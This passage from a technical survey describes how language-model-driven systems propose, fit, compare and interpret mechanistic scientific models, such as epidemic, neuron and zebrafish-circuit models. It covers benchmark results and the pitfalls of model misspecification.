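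A run can pass without finding the right formula. In one example, MDA passed with a formula that multiplied the true law by three unnecessary factors. In another, the true rate was proportional to a power of the concentration. MDA chose a formula that levels off at high concentrations and failed, while LLM-AutoSciLab passed with a power law.

Murphy also tested MDA on systems with hidden variables. One test used 30 virtual diabetes patients, each with 13 variables that MDA could not observe. MDA observed glucose and insulin during two six-hour episodes, then chose the meals and insulin doses for four more. It predicted the effect of new meals and doses on glucose much better than the competing methods did, but it predicted insulin only as well as simple regressions on past values.

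Another test used six simulated Hodgkin-Huxley neurons, each with one extra mechanism. The language model was told only that there might be an additional current of unknown kind. For one of these neurons, Murphy compared results from the same set of candidates with and without simulating the random opening and closing of ion channels. The error on new stimuli was 0.38 with this randomness and 7.41 without it. As with G-Sim's hospital simulator, a poor fitting method could have made good structures look bad.

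Murphy judges MDA by its predictions and does not present MDA's weights as reliable probabilities that a mechanism is right. One reason is that the language model often sets each parameter's allowed range after seeing the data. A narrow range around a good fit raises the marginal likelihood, so the data count twice, much as they do through ModelSMC's feedback.

### Comparing simulators in pairs

Mishra-Sharma's system takes a written description and a fixed data set. Claude Opus 4.6 writes eight simulator programs per round, each with its own priors, and neural networks do the statistical analysis. Mishra-Sharma trains networks to compare two programs directly, whereas ModelSMC scores each program separately.

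For programs A and B, the computer draws parameters from each program's prior and simulates data. A network f(x) then trains on both sets of simulations. The penalty is e^(f(x)/2) for data from A and e^(−f(x)/2) for data from B, so the network should return low values for the first and high values for the second. For a given x, the average penalty is smallest when

p(x|A) e^(f(x)/2) = p(x|B) e^(−f(x)/2)

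which gives f(x) = log[p(x|B)/p(x|A)], the logarithm of the Bayes factor. If A is separate orders, B is the set menu and the receipt reads 70, the network should return log 5.5, or about 1.7. It never has to estimate how probable the receipt is under either structure alone.

Eight programs form 28 pairs. Since each comparison has some error, the results can contradict one another, for instance by ranking A above B, B above C and C above A. Mishra-Sharma therefore gives each program one score, chosen so that the differences between scores match all 28 comparisons as closely as possible. After the last round, Mishra-Sharma uses neural posterior estimation to infer the parameters of the leading programs.

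All the tests used simulated data with a known answer. In the epidemic test, the system received ten noisy counts of infected people from a population of 1,000. It identified SIR in eight of ten runs, SIS (in which people can catch the disease again after recovering) in nine, and SEIR (which adds a group of people who are infected but not yet infectious) in only five. The language model had proposed SEIR at the start of every run, but the extra group delays the epidemic only slightly, and ten noisy counts often could not reveal the delay. When they cannot, the marginal likelihood favours the simpler model.

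Mishra-Sharma writes that the posterior spreads across models when the data can't distinguish them, and it did so among variants of SIR. But of the ten SEIR runs, five succeeded, with all the probability going to SEIR, while in the other five, SIR variants dominated. Different noise in each run may explain some of this difference, but a scientist with a single data set could still have received a confident wrong answer.

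The last test concerned dark matter. When a galaxy bends the light of another galaxy behind it, small clumps of dark matter faintly distort the image. Here the simulator was fixed, and Claude proposed only settings and priors for it. From four images at a time, the system identified the right family of clumps in 14 of 18 runs. The number of clumps was harder to determine. In one run the true average was 35 per galaxy, but the estimate from four images was 4, with a standard deviation of 2. With 20 images, the estimate was 36, with a standard deviation of 10.

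The first estimate looks precise but is far from the true value. Four images provided little evidence to distinguish few clumps from many, so the marginal likelihood was highest for the candidate with the narrowest prior, which happened to allow only a few clumps. Mishra-Sharma advises treating such a result as a sign that more data are needed, and checking that the priors include the values a scientist wants to test.

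### Fitting to group averages

Rare diseases may have few patients, and privacy rules can prevent hospitals from sharing patient records. AgentODE, the system that Yang and colleagues used to model a rare skin disease, works from statistics about the whole group, including the average course of each blood value, the variation between patients and the correlations between changes in different values.

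In AgentODE the language model does the fitting as well as the building. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 proposes differential equations in a loop adapted from LLM-SR. For each structure, it also proposes a distribution for every parameter, from which a program simulates groups of patients. GPT-5.2 then sees plots of the real and simulated groups, writes a diagnosis of the differences and adjusts the distributions, for up to ten rounds. A numerical score called the synthetic likelihood measures each attempt:

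log SL = −½ [log|Σ| + (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)]

The vector s contains the real group's statistics, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the same statistics across the simulated groups. The score is high when the real statistics are typical of the simulated ones.

AgentODE's parameter distributions describe how patients differ and are not posteriors. If all patients cleared a drug at the same rate, the distribution for that rate should shrink to a single value, even if the data left the value uncertain. AgentODE compares model structures by the average gap between real and simulated statistics instead of by marginal likelihood, and this measure has no built-in penalty for extra parameters.

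Yang and colleagues tested the system on three simulated systems and two sets of patient data. The table gives the root-mean-square error. The last two methods had access to individual records.

| Data | AgentODE | AgentODE without repeated adjustment | LLM-SR, adapted | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell death | 0.079 | 0.111 | 0.024 | 0.134 |
| Polymer chemistry | 0.689 | 1.81 | 0.508 | 0.257 |
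| Drug and immune response | 0.064 | 0.259 | 0.015 | 0.685 |
| Acute kidney injury | 2.56 | 3.80 | 2.58 | 6.16 |
| Rare skin disease | 0.644 | 0.628 | 0.532 | 0.528 |

Group statistics were enough to match LLM-SR on the kidney patients, but LLM-SR's access to individual records gave it an advantage on every other data set. Repeated adjustment reduced the error in four of the five cases. A language model can therefore improve a fit by reading plots, although Yang and colleagues note that it doesn't replace numerical optimization when full records are available.

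For the skin disease, they argue that low error is a poor guide because the competing methods had fitted noise in individual records. AgentODE's equations resembled a model experts had developed independently. But the version without repeated adjustment also produced an implausible structure, even though it used the same group statistics, so the choice of data can't be the whole explanation. GPT-5.2 may also have learned from the same medical literature as the experts, which would make the resemblance weaker evidence than it seems.

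### Exploring, criticizing and revising

When individual records are available, a hierarchical model can describe both the patients and the groups they belong to. Suppose hospitals' average recovery times have a mean of five days and a standard deviation of one day, and patients' recovery times within each hospital have a standard deviation of four days. If four patients at one hospital took ten days on average, the model would estimate that hospital's true average at only six days, because an average from four patients is imprecise. If 64 patients there had the same average, the estimate would be nine days.

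Statisticians usually write probabilistic models by hand and revise them many times. *AgentBayes* (Farhang, Erickson and colleagues, 2026) divides this work between two agents. The Interactor writes code to explore the data and make plots. The Modeler uses the findings to write several probabilistic programs with different structures and fits them. The Interactor then looks for mismatches between the fitted models and the data, partly through posterior predictive checks of its own design, and the Modeler revises the programs.

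The data and posterior samples stay in a separate computing environment, and the agents exchange only short written reports. AgentBayes can therefore handle data sets too large for a language model's prompt. According to Farhang and colleagues, it does in hours what can take experts days or weeks. In their case studies on real data, the agent found overlooked patterns and changed its models to include them. However, the correct answer isn't known for real data, and an agent that makes enough plots will also find patterns that arose by chance.

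General-purpose coding agents can now do similar work without a dedicated system. *automodel* (2026) provides a reusable set of instructions for such agents and demonstrates it with case studies from five scientific fields.

### A simulated fish with a known circuit

To test whether a search recovers the right mechanism, researchers need a system whose mechanism they already know. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski, 2026) used a simulated zebrafish larva that swims and turns in response to moving stripes. The task was to predict the activity of 36 neural units. Eight receive signals from the eyes, 24 combine those signals into patterns of motion, and four control swimming.

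Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote programs that calculate the next state of all 36 units from their current state, the visual input and whether the fish is swimming. A tree search pursued several lines of development and scored each program by its prediction error over 256 steps. The programs could contain neural networks, which were trained before scoring. The researchers used three patterns of motion for the search and kept a fourth for the final test.

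They ran the search twice. In the first run, Gemini could write any program of this kind. In the second, it also received the circuit's general layout and a wiring diagram, which listed the connections but not their strengths or whether they excite or inhibit. Activity in the table below is on a scale from 0 to 1. To measure the connectivity error, they calculated how a small change in each unit affects every other unit, then compared the result with the true circuit.

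| | Without wiring diagram | With wiring diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Best program: error on familiar motion | 0.00005 | 0.00001 |
| Best program: error on new motion | 0.13995 | 0.00027 |
| Best program: connectivity error | 8.33 | 0.26 |
| Top 50 programs, median: error on new motion | 0.00833 | 0.00030 |
| Top 50 programs, median: connectivity error | 7.58 | 0.34 |

The best program without the wiring diagram was almost perfect on familiar motion, but its error rose about 2,800-fold on the new pattern. In the real circuit, the 24 motion units respond to the eight units before them. The program had largely replaced these inputs with connections among the motion units that do not exist in the fish. It could therefore predict familiar sequences from memory without processing what the fish saw.

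Judged by the medians, a typical program from the same search did much better on new motion than the top-ranked one, but its connectivity was nearly as wrong. Success on one new stimulus therefore doesn't establish that a program has the right mechanism.

Given the wiring diagram, the search recovered the pattern of excitation and inhibition and the relative strengths of the connections. This is a success, but the researchers had given Gemini much of the structure in advance, and the final program still contained small neural networks. The simulation also made every unit visible, whereas recordings from real brains are noisy and incomplete.

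Lueckmann and colleagues also tested the true circuit without its visual input. It then predicted activity less accurately than simply assuming that activity would stay at its recent average. The simulated activity died away, whereas in the fish the moving stripes kept activity going. A search that left out the visual input and ranked programs by error would therefore have rejected the true circuit.

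### Counting errors and crashes

A program has to run before anyone can check whether its mechanism is right. In NIMM, a benchmark with nine data sets on infectious diseases, lung cancer and the strength of metal alloys, Guan and colleagues count the programs that fail to run. The benchmark covers hybrid models, in which a neural network estimates the parameters of a mechanistic model from data. For an epidemic, the network can supply a different transmission rate for every place and date.

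In the harder version of the task, the language model has to write both parts. Programs it wrote in a single attempt ran without errors 69% of the time on average across both versions. The table compares HDTwinGen, which repeatedly revises one program, with the team's own agent, NIMMGen, on the harder version. The errors in the table are averages over three runs, and their units differ between data sets.

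| Data | Black-box network, error | HDTwinGen, error | HDTwinGen, code that runs | NIMMGen, error | NIMMGen, code that runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, Bogotá | 634 | 765 | 57% | 399 | 98% |
| COVID-19, Medellín | 587 | 676 | 80% | 530 | 84% |
| Influenza, United States | 86.7 | 163.7 | 60% | 8.1 | 89% |
| Resistant infections, Virginia | 167 | 133 | 56% | 39 | 99% |
| Lung cancer, untreated | 3.48 | 1.97 | 74% | 0.35 | 89% |
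| Lung cancer, chemotherapy | 0.62 | 1.63 | 72% | 0.12 | 85% |
| Lung cancer, chemotherapy and radiation | 0.93 | 1.47 | 79% | 0.23 | 89% |
| Alloys, face-centred cubic | 213 | 209 | 80% | 176 | 87% |
| Alloys, body-centred cubic | 235 | 213 | 74% | 190 | 88% |

HDTwinGen did worse than the black-box network on five of the nine data sets, while NIMMGen had the lowest error on all of them. Its improvement over HDTwinGen ranged from 11% for one class of alloys to 95% for influenza. The results for Medellín varied so much between runs that NIMMGen's lead there is uncertain.

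NIMMGen's error also depended on the language model. On the easier version of the influenza task, where the neural network was already in place, the error was 7.6 with GPT-4.1 and between 20 and 24 with two open models. All three models are now old, so a current model would probably produce fewer crashes.

Neither measure checks whether a model's mechanism is correct. An SIR model whose transmission rate can change from week to week can match many different case curves even if its structure is wrong, because the neural network can adjust the rate to compensate. Guan and colleagues simulated social distancing in Bogotá with one of their models and found that stronger measures reduced infections, as expected. They acknowledge that they still need a way to check whether each part of a generated model makes scientific sense.

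### The systems side by side

| System | Structure | Uncertainty over parameters | Uncertainty over structures | Chooses experiments | Type of test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDA, by Murphy | Open | Posterior in some tests, best values only in others | Approximate weights within the current pool | Yes | Prediction of new experiments on simulated systems |
| Program synthesis, by Mishra-Sharma | Open for epidemics, fixed simulator for dark matter | Posterior for the leading programs | Probabilities among the last round's programs | No | Recovery of a known model from simulated data |
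| AgentODE, by Yang and colleagues | Open | Differences between patients only | None | No | Three simulated systems and two groups of patients |
| AgentBayes, by Farhang and colleagues | Open | Posterior | Several structures fitted side by side | No | Case studies on real data |
| Zebrafish search, by Lueckmann and colleagues | Open, or limited by a wiring diagram | None | None | No | New stimulus and comparison with the true circuit |
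| NIMMGen, by Guan and colleagues | Open | None | None | No | Prediction error and share of code that runs |

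## Interpreting a model once it fits

A search like ModelSMC's can return a program of several hundred lines. Even if the program reproduces recordings from a neuron, a neuroscientist still has to learn something about the neuron from it. Macke and colleagues discuss this step under the heading "Lost in translation".

To interpret a program that fits, the neuroscientist has to describe its mechanism, find out which conclusions hold across all the programs that fit, and work out what the result means for neuroscience. Success at one task does not guarantee success at the others. A language model can describe a program perfectly when a quite different program fits just as well, and a conclusion can hold in every program that fits without being important to neuroscience.

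### Describing the mechanism

The short summary that ModelSMC's language model writes with each program is quick to read, but it can be wrong because it describes the intended program, which may differ from the code. Names in a program can also mislead. In the neuron experiment, a reader relying on the labels in the starting program would count two extra ion channels that no equation uses.

The equations are a safer guide. In the run that Wahl and colleagues print, the M-current, the slow potassium current that the language model recommended, has this form:

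I_M = g_M · p · (V − E_K), with dp/dt = (p∞ − p)/τ_p

p∞ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(V−V½)/10))

τ_p = τ_max / (3.3 · (e^((V−V½)/20) + e^(−(V−V½)/20)))

Here p is the fraction of channels that are open, p∞ is the value it moves toward at a given voltage, and τ_p is the time this takes. The fit determines g_M, τ_max and V½, the voltage at which half the channels would eventually open. The language model predicted a V½ of around −35 millivolts.

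Suppose τ_max is 1,000 milliseconds. At a resting voltage of −70 millivolts, only 3% of the channels are open. During a pulse the voltage might be at +20 millivolts for one millisecond, which moves p about 5% of the way to fully open. The channels then close slowly. At −60 millivolts the time constant is 80 milliseconds, so if the next pulse comes 20 milliseconds later, more than three-quarters of the increase remains. The open fraction therefore builds up from pulse to pulse. Potassium flowing out through these channels holds the voltage down, so each pulse takes longer to arrive than the one before, which neuroscientists call spike-frequency adaptation.

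A scientist can check this description by setting g_M to zero and running the program again. If the firing no longer slows down, the M-current caused the slowing in the program. This doesn't show that the neuron contains an M-current, because neurons have other slow potassium currents, including some that calcium switches on, and these can slow the firing too. The name "M-current" came from the language model, and the recordings only support a current that behaves roughly as these equations describe.

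### Comparing the programs that fit

If the weights of the programs are posterior probabilities, the probability of a conclusion is the total weight of the programs in which it holds. In the earlier example, the four neuron programs A, B, C and D have weights of 0.705, 0.259, 0.035 and 0.0002. Suppose A adds only an M-current, B and C each add an M-current and a different second channel, and D adds nothing. The probability of an M-current is then 99.98%, although no single program has more than 71%. The probability of a second channel is 29%, so that question remains open.

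Real programs do not come with such labels. Wahl and colleagues had run ModelSMC ten times on ten recordings from mouse cortex, which left them with 1,445 programs that had a usable score. To sort them, they used a language model in two steps. It first described the added channels in about 15% of the programs, drawn from all levels of quality, and merged its descriptions into a list of 11 subtypes. The subtypes differ in details such as whether a channel also inactivates and whether its speed depends on the voltage. The language model then assigned all 1,445 programs to these subtypes, and the researchers compared the weights. These are the counts for the broader families:

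| Channels added to the starting program | Programs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| M-current alone | 1,084 | 75.0% |
| M-current and persistent sodium current | 216 | 14.9% |
| M-current and h-current (opens when the voltage falls) | 80 | 5.5% |
| M-current and A-type potassium current (brief and fast) | 35 | 2.4% |
| None | 10 | 0.7% |
| Unknown | 11 | 0.8% |

The counts add up to 1,436, so nine programs are missing from the breakdown.

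Programs with the M-current alone ranked first in nine of the ten runs. The starting program without additions scored slightly worse, and programs that paired the M-current with a second channel generally did worse too. The paper confusingly describes the M-current programs as having the "lowest weights", although a low weight would normally mean a poor model. These "weights" must be negative logarithms, for which lower is better, because the appendix marks rank 1 as the best and Wahl and colleagues attribute the starting program's low values to its already good fit.

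About 98% of the programs contain an M-current. This mostly reflects what the language model proposed, starting with its first recommendation in the printed run, so 98% is not the probability that the neuron has an M-current.

A test without a language model illustrates the difference between shares and probabilities. Wahl and colleagues gave the algorithm 20 ready-made statistical models, one of which had generated the data. The scores left practically no doubt about which one was correct, yet its share of the population levelled off at about 80%. The reason is that the algorithm replaced a fifth of the population with random candidates in every round, and one in 20 of those was the correct model by chance:

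0.8 + 0.2/20 = 0.81

Scores are more informative than counts, but the ranking of the neuron programs also has weaknesses. One is that, apart from a few unknown or missing programs, the breakdown compares only programs with the M-current alone, programs with the M-current and other channels, and programs with none of these channels. No family has a different channel alone, so the comparison cannot show whether an h-current or a persistent sodium current by itself would have done equally well.

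The size of the families may matter too. Wahl and colleagues do not state whether a family's rank depends on its best program or on a typical one. If it depends on the best, large families have an advantage. Even if the choice of channels made no difference to the fit, a program with the M-current alone would come first in about 76% of runs, because there are so many such programs, and the chance of this happening in at least nine of ten runs would be about 27%. The researchers also compared the whole distribution of scores for each subtype, which does not have this bias, and the comparison supported the same conclusion.

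The improvement was also modest. The starting program scored about 26 per recording, and the best program in a median run scored 25.6. Because the 26 is rounded, the total gain over ten recordings could be anywhere from zero to about nine units. A gain of nine units would be overwhelming evidence, with odds of about 8,000 to 1, but a gain of one unit would mean odds of less than 3 to 1.

Some of this gain may not come from a new channel. Programs did better when they also corrected E_K, the voltage at which potassium stops flowing, which the starting program fixes at −107 millivolts. If that value is wrong for these cells, an extra potassium current could partly compensate for the error. Scoring the starting program with the corrected E_K and no new channel would show how much of the gain comes from the correction alone.

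The scores also leave out spike-frequency adaptation, the effect for which the M-current is best known. In adaptation, the gaps between pulses grow longer over time, but none of the seven features, which include the number of pulses and several voltage statistics, captures the order of events. Moving the long gaps to the start would leave all seven practically unchanged. The evidence for the M-current must therefore be indirect, for instance through its effect on the voltage between pulses. Wahl and colleagues report that the extended model improved the match to spike-frequency adaptation in particular, but the prompt given to the language model described the pulses as evenly spaced.

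The analysis shows only that, among the programs the language model wrote, one slow potassium current was enough and a second channel did not usually improve the score. An experimenter could test this by blocking the M-current with a drug in the same type of cell and comparing the change in firing with the program's prediction.

Wahl and colleagues took a published model of how the body regulates potassium and replaced its rule for aldosterone, a hormone that makes the kidneys excrete potassium, with a constant. They then used ModelSMC to find a better rule from 40 measurements. Every run arrived at a narrow family of feedback rules close to the published one, and qualitatively different rules got negligible weight. The researchers infer that the data can rule out broad classes of alternatives. This follows only if the language model wrote good versions of those alternatives. The original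 model was published in 2022, so the language model may have learned its rule in training and written worse versions of the alternatives, or none at all.

### A formula that solved a puzzle

A conclusion that holds across all the fitted programs may still be of little scientific interest. In a mouse vision project that Tilbury, Kwon and colleagues published in 2025, an AI system found a formula and people then worked out why it mattered.

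Many neurons in the visual cortex respond most strongly to edges at a particular orientation. A tuning curve describes how a neuron's response falls off as the edge turns away from that orientation. Neuroscientists usually draw this curve as one or two smooth Gaussian bumps. The Transmitter's *How to collaborate with AI* reports that such curves did not match the joint activity of large groups of neurons. Recordings showed a high-dimensional code, meaning that it takes many independent patterns of activity to describe the group's responses. Smooth bumps predict that a few patterns should be enough.

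The team had a language model write equations for the tuning curve, and a fixed program scored each one by how well it fitted the recordings. The prompts contained earlier equations with their scores, along with plots of where they deviated from the real curves. After 45 minutes, a few hundred equations and $8.25 in fees, the search had found a better one. Its main change was to make the exponent in the Gaussian adjustable. In simplified form, the response to an edge that is x degrees away from the preferred orientation is proportional to

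e^(−(|x|/w)^p)

where w is the width of the curve. A Gaussian has p = 2. When p drops to 1 or below, the top of the curve becomes a sharp point. Other sciences commonly use this function, called a stretched exponential, but neuroscientists had not.

For a single neuron, the new formula was only modestly better, because it improved the fit just around the peak. For the whole group, it predicted a high-dimensional code that matched the data almost perfectly. The mathematical reason is that a tuning curve can produce such a code only if it is not infinitely differentiable, so it must have a corner or some other break in its smoothness.

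A simplified population shows why. Suppose all neurons have the same curve and their preferred orientations are spread evenly. The independent patterns of activity are then waves of increasing frequency across the population. The variance in the nth pattern is proportional to the square of the curve's nth Fourier coefficient, which measures how much of that wave the curve contains. A smooth bump needs hardly any high-frequency waves, but a sharp point cannot be built without them. If we measure orientation so that the full range of 180 degrees equals 2π, the variances are proportional to

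e^(−w²n²/2) for p = 2

1/(1 + w²n²)² for p = 1

The table shows the variance in each pattern as a percentage of the variance in the first, for a width of w = 0.5 (about 14 degrees).

| Pattern | Gaussian, p = 2 | Sharp peak, p = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5th | 5% | 3% |
| 10th | 0.0004% | 0.2% |
| 20th | less than 10⁻¹⁹% | 0.015% |

The two curves are nearly the same up to the fifth pattern. By the twentieth, the Gaussian has no measurable variance left, while the sharp peak still has a little. With p below 1, the decline is slower still. In general, the variance eventually falls in proportion to n^(−2(p+1)), so doubling n divides it by 16 when p = 1 and by 8 when p = 0.5.

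This is better evidence than a good fit alone, because the search used no information about the puzzle it solved. The score measured only how well an equation matched single neurons. The researchers already knew that a high-dimensional code rules out smooth curves, but they had not given the language model this information. They later found similar coding in head-direction cells, which respond to the direction an animal is facing.

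The sharp peak matters, rather than the exact formula. Other curves with a sharp point would also produce a high-dimensional code, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer the stretched exponential. Recordings also cannot prove that the point is perfectly sharp, because rounding the curve over the last degree would change only the patterns beyond about the thirtieth. A neuroscientist can safely conclude that the peaks are sharper than a Gaussian allows, down to the resolution of the data.

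People chose the question, the data and the score, and they recognised what the formula meant. The researchers planned this division of work, so it does not show that a language model would have failed to make the connection if asked. The short formula was still valuable. A neural network with the same predictions would have had the same sharp peaks, but the researchers would have had to find them among its weights before they could prove anything. Some systems may not allow such a short description. The Harvard biologist Bence Ölveczky suggests in The Transmitter's *When traditional mechanistic approaches no longer work* (2026) that complex behaviours may require a new concept of understanding.

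### Testing an explanation on a reader

It is harder to measure how well somebody has explained a program than how well the program fits. One approach is to test whether a reader can use the explanation to make predictions. An AI agent investigates a simulated world, choosing experiments and revising its theory over several rounds. It then explains its findings to a novice, usually another language model, that did not see the experiments. Both predict the results of new experiments. If the agent predicts well and the novice does not, the explanation failed to convey something the agent had learned.

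An agent might explain an outbreak by writing that the disease spreads through contact and that people recover after a while. This is correct, but a novice couldn't use it to tell whether closing the schools would stop the growth. If the explanation also includes the transmission rate (β = 0.4), the recovery rate (γ = 0.2) and the rule that growth depends on their difference, the novice can work out that halving contacts is just enough to stop the growth.

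The weakness of this test is that a language model can bypass the explanation. It has read about epidemics in its training data and may answer correctly whatever the agent wrote. The novice's accuracy is therefore a poor measure. A better one is how much the explanation improves the novice's predictions:

gain = log₂ q(y|e) − log₂ q(y)

Here y is the correct answer, e is the explanation, and q is the probability the novice assigns to y, with or without e. If that probability rises from 50% to 90%, the gain is 0.85 bits. If it rises from 90% to 92%, the novice is right slightly more often than in the first case, but the gain is only 0.03 bits because almost all of the novice's success comes from what it already knew.

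Researchers can also give the novice a deliberately wrong explanation, which should make it do worse if it relies on the text. If its probability for the correct answer falls from 50% to 10%, the gain is −2.3 bits. If it stays at 50%, the novice is ignoring the text, and a high score after a correct explanation would be weak evidence that the explanation helped. Invented systems also help test whether the novice uses the text, because it cannot have learned their rules beforehand.

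Two other shortcuts don't depend on background knowledge. If the novice also receives the data, it can fit its own model. And if the agent knows the questions, it can write a list of answers instead of an explanation. Researchers can prevent both by withholding the data from the novice and choosing the questions after the agent has finished writing.

The choice of questions also determines whether the test rewards a true mechanism. For centuries, physicians believed that bad air from swamps and sewers caused disease. A novice who learned this theory could have predicted quite well where cholera would break out, since foul smells and contaminated water often occur together. The theory would fail to predict what happened if someone removed the smell but left the water contaminated. A test of explanations therefore needs questions about interventions, and the simulated world must contain the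 true mechanism to supply the answers.

The same score can measure whether an agent explains its uncertainty honestly. Suppose SIR and logistic growth fit the early outbreak equally well and are equally probable, and the novice must predict whether the outbreak will die out. An agent that describes only logistic growth might leave the novice 99% sure that it will not. If it does die out, the novice gave the correct answer a probability of 1% and scores log₂ 0.01, or −6.6 bits. An agent that describes both models leaves the novice at 50%, which scores −1 bit either way. The confident explanation averages −3.3 bits over the two equally likely outcomes, so the agent does better by describing both models.

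## When a model that fits is still wrong

A mistake in one step can carry into the next without spoiling the fit. This happens when a model leaves out an important cause and its fitted parameters take values that compensate for the omission.

### An outbreak that people slowed themselves

A hypothetical city of a million people has β = 0.4 and γ = 0.2, as before, and testing finds half of all infections. People behave normally for about three weeks. Then they start staying at home, and by day 60 they have 27% of their usual contacts. An epidemiologist who doesn't know this fits an SIR model with a constant β to the reported cases. The model has one extra parameter, the share of infections that testing finds.

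| Day | Contacts, compared with normal | Reported so far | Really infected so far | Infected so far in the fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 98% | 0.3% | 0.6% | 3% |
| 30 | 86% | 1.8% | 3.5% | 18% |
| 40 | 56% | 5.0% | 10% | 50% |
| 50 | 34% | 7.0% | 14% | 70% |
| 60 | 27% | 7.7% | 15% | 77% |

With these contact levels, the fitted model matches the reported cases exactly, because new infections depend on the product of contacts and the susceptible share. On day 40, people have 56% of their usual contacts and 90% of the population is susceptible, so the product is 50%. In the fitted model, people have all their usual contacts and 50% of the population is susceptible, which gives the same product. The fitted model has 500,000 infections for 50,000 reported cases, so the share of infections found by testing is 10% instead of 50%. The values of β and γ are correct, but the testing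 parameter also includes the effect of people staying at home. Real behaviour would not follow this curve so closely, though noise in the counts could hide a modest difference.

Interpreting the fitted model then gives a false cause for the decline. In the fitted program, the outbreak fades because too few people are left to infect. A language model could describe this mechanism accurately, and the city might conclude that it can drop its precautions. The fitted model forecasts that infections will keep falling by about 10% a day. In reality, 85% of people are still susceptible, so if contacts returned to normal, infections would grow at 0.4 × 0.85 − 0.2 = 0.14 per day and double every five days.

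An automated search such as ModelSMC might not find the error either. A program in which contacts change would fit the case counts no better than SIR, and it would need extra parameters for when and how far contacts fell, so the marginal likelihood would normally favour SIR, the simpler but false explanation.

A measurement from outside the case counts can expose it. Suppose a separate study shows that testing finds half of all infections, so that about 15% of the city has caught the disease. In an SIR model, the share z infected by the end of an outbreak satisfies

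ln(1 − z) = −(β/γ)z

For z = 0.15 this gives β/γ ≈ 1.08. Early growth requires β − γ = 0.2, so γ would have to be about 2.4 per day, meaning infections last about ten hours. The model's cases would also fall much faster after the peak than the city's did. The epidemiologist would see from either the poor fit or the absurd recovery rate that the model's structure needs to change.

### Why more data and a trained network may not help

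Statisticians call a model misspecified when no setting of its parameters reproduces the process behind the data. Fitting often uses only a few features of the data. *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Kelly, Warne and colleagues, 2025), a review of the problem, calls a model incompatible when no setting can match even those features. The constant-β model is compatible with the city's case counts while the testing share is free to vary, but becomes incompatible once the epidemiologist fixes that share at 50%.

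Bayes' rule gives no warning in either case. As data accumulate, the posterior narrows around what statisticians call the pseudo-true value,

θ* = argmin ∫ p*(x) log[p*(x)/p(x|θ)] dx

where p* is the real distribution of the data. The integral measures how far the model's distribution is from the real one, so θ* is the least bad setting. For the city it includes a testing share of 10%, and more case counts would only make the epidemiologist surer of it.

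When the model is wrong, a neural estimator may also approximate the model's posterior badly. Suppose a third diner joined the other two, and the bill came to 130 euros. Exact inference that assumes two diners gives a confident but wrong answer of 64 euros each, with a standard deviation of 7, when the real shares are probably about 43. A neural posterior estimation (NPE) network might not return that same answer. Its 10,000 simulated training bills would probably include none above 120 euros, so the network has to extrapolate, and nothing in its training penalised silly or overconfident answers for bills that large.

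Testing a network on data held back from training, the usual safeguard in machine learning, doesn't catch this. The review by Kelly and colleagues points out that the held-back data come from the same simulator, so a good score doesn't show how the network will perform on real data that the simulator cannot produce. *Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation* (2026) contrasts this with conventional sampling from a known likelihood, which at least converges to the pseudo-true value, a wrong value that scientists can still interpret.

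Neural methods don't all fail in the same way. In one example from the review, the assumed model is a time series in which a single parameter sets the correlation between successive values. The data actually come from a process whose volatility changes and whose successive values are uncorrelated, so the sensible estimate is zero. Approximate Bayesian computation and NPE both gave that estimate, but neural likelihood estimation put the parameter at the edge of its allowed range. Kelly and colleagues found it hard to predict which method would work well with a wrong model.

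### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to fit only the features that matter and that the model can reproduce. If the epidemiologist used just the first three weeks of cases, the fit would give the right growth rate but leave the testing share almost undetermined.

Another remedy replaces the likelihood. In 2023, Gao, Deistler and Macke, in *Generalized Bayesian Inference for Scientific Simulators via Amortized Cost Estimation*, used a cost that measures how far simulations are from the data:

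p(θ|x) ∝ e^(−w·cost(θ, x)) p(θ)

If the cost is the negative log-likelihood and w is 1, this is Bayes' rule. With a cost that penalizes large mismatches less, a few strange measurements no longer dominate the result. Estimating the cost normally takes many simulations at every parameter setting, so Gao and colleagues trained a network to predict it. Their method still needed a random walk to sample the posterior. *Amortized Simulation-Based Inference in Generalized Bayes via Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) removes that step by training a network to return the posterior directly for any w.

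The drawback is that the width of the posterior now depends on the scientist's choice of cost function and w. The 2025 review reports that keeping the likelihood and only lowering w was ineffective or even harmful with likelihoods learned from simulations, because it widens the posterior without moving its peak.

A further approach gives the model an explicit error term:

observed feature = simulated feature + correction

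The prior keeps each correction near zero unless the data support a larger one, so a large correction identifies a feature that the model can't reproduce. In the city, with the testing share fixed at 50% and γ measured in patients, the total number of cases would probably need a large correction. *Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified Simulators* (Kelly, Frazier and colleagues, 2026) combines such corrections with a pilot run that takes little compute and discards simulations far from the real data, so that the network trains on relevant examples. This improved accuracy and calibration on two synthetic problems and one real one, but the trained network works for only one data set, so the benefit of amortization is lost.

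Scientists can also run more simulations after training and refine the network's posterior with a random walk that compares the new simulations with the data. *Neural Estimation of Summary Statistics for Simulation-Based Inference with Non-Asymptotic Guarantees* (2026) reports that this made the posterior's predictions markedly better in a test on real radio measurements with a simulator known to be wrong.

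However, better predictions do not make the parameters meaningful. *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* (2025) warns that some ways of adapting a network to real data improve its predictions by corrupting the definition of θ. The definition of the testing share in the city was corrupted in the same way, even though no such method was used. None of these remedies would have helped there, because the fit left no mismatch to correct. *A Review of Diffusion-based Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) concludes that no method fully corrects for a structurally wrong simulator.

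### Programs that reproduce history and fail on changes

Two models can fit past data equally well and still predict different effects from an intervention, because the intervention changes something that never varied in the data, or that always varied together with something else. In the city, contacts and reported immunity moved together, so it was impossible to tell from the data which one had slowed the outbreak.

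*Reproducing History Is Not Enough* (Abdul-Muumin, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues, November 2026) measured how often this happens with simulators written by language models. The programs simulated loan applications, a pharmacy, factory production and a computer cluster. Each language model received a document with the rules of the process and records of past runs. The researchers then asked what-if questions, such as when a case would have finished if one worker had been absent that morning. They fixed every random event in advance so that each question had one exact answer, which they took from reference simulators that had been checked separately.

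In the records for one loan program, every applicant had spent exactly one day on a form. The program read each applicant's duration but always used one day, so it reproduced every recorded outcome. For a hypothetical applicant who finished in one second, it still used one day.

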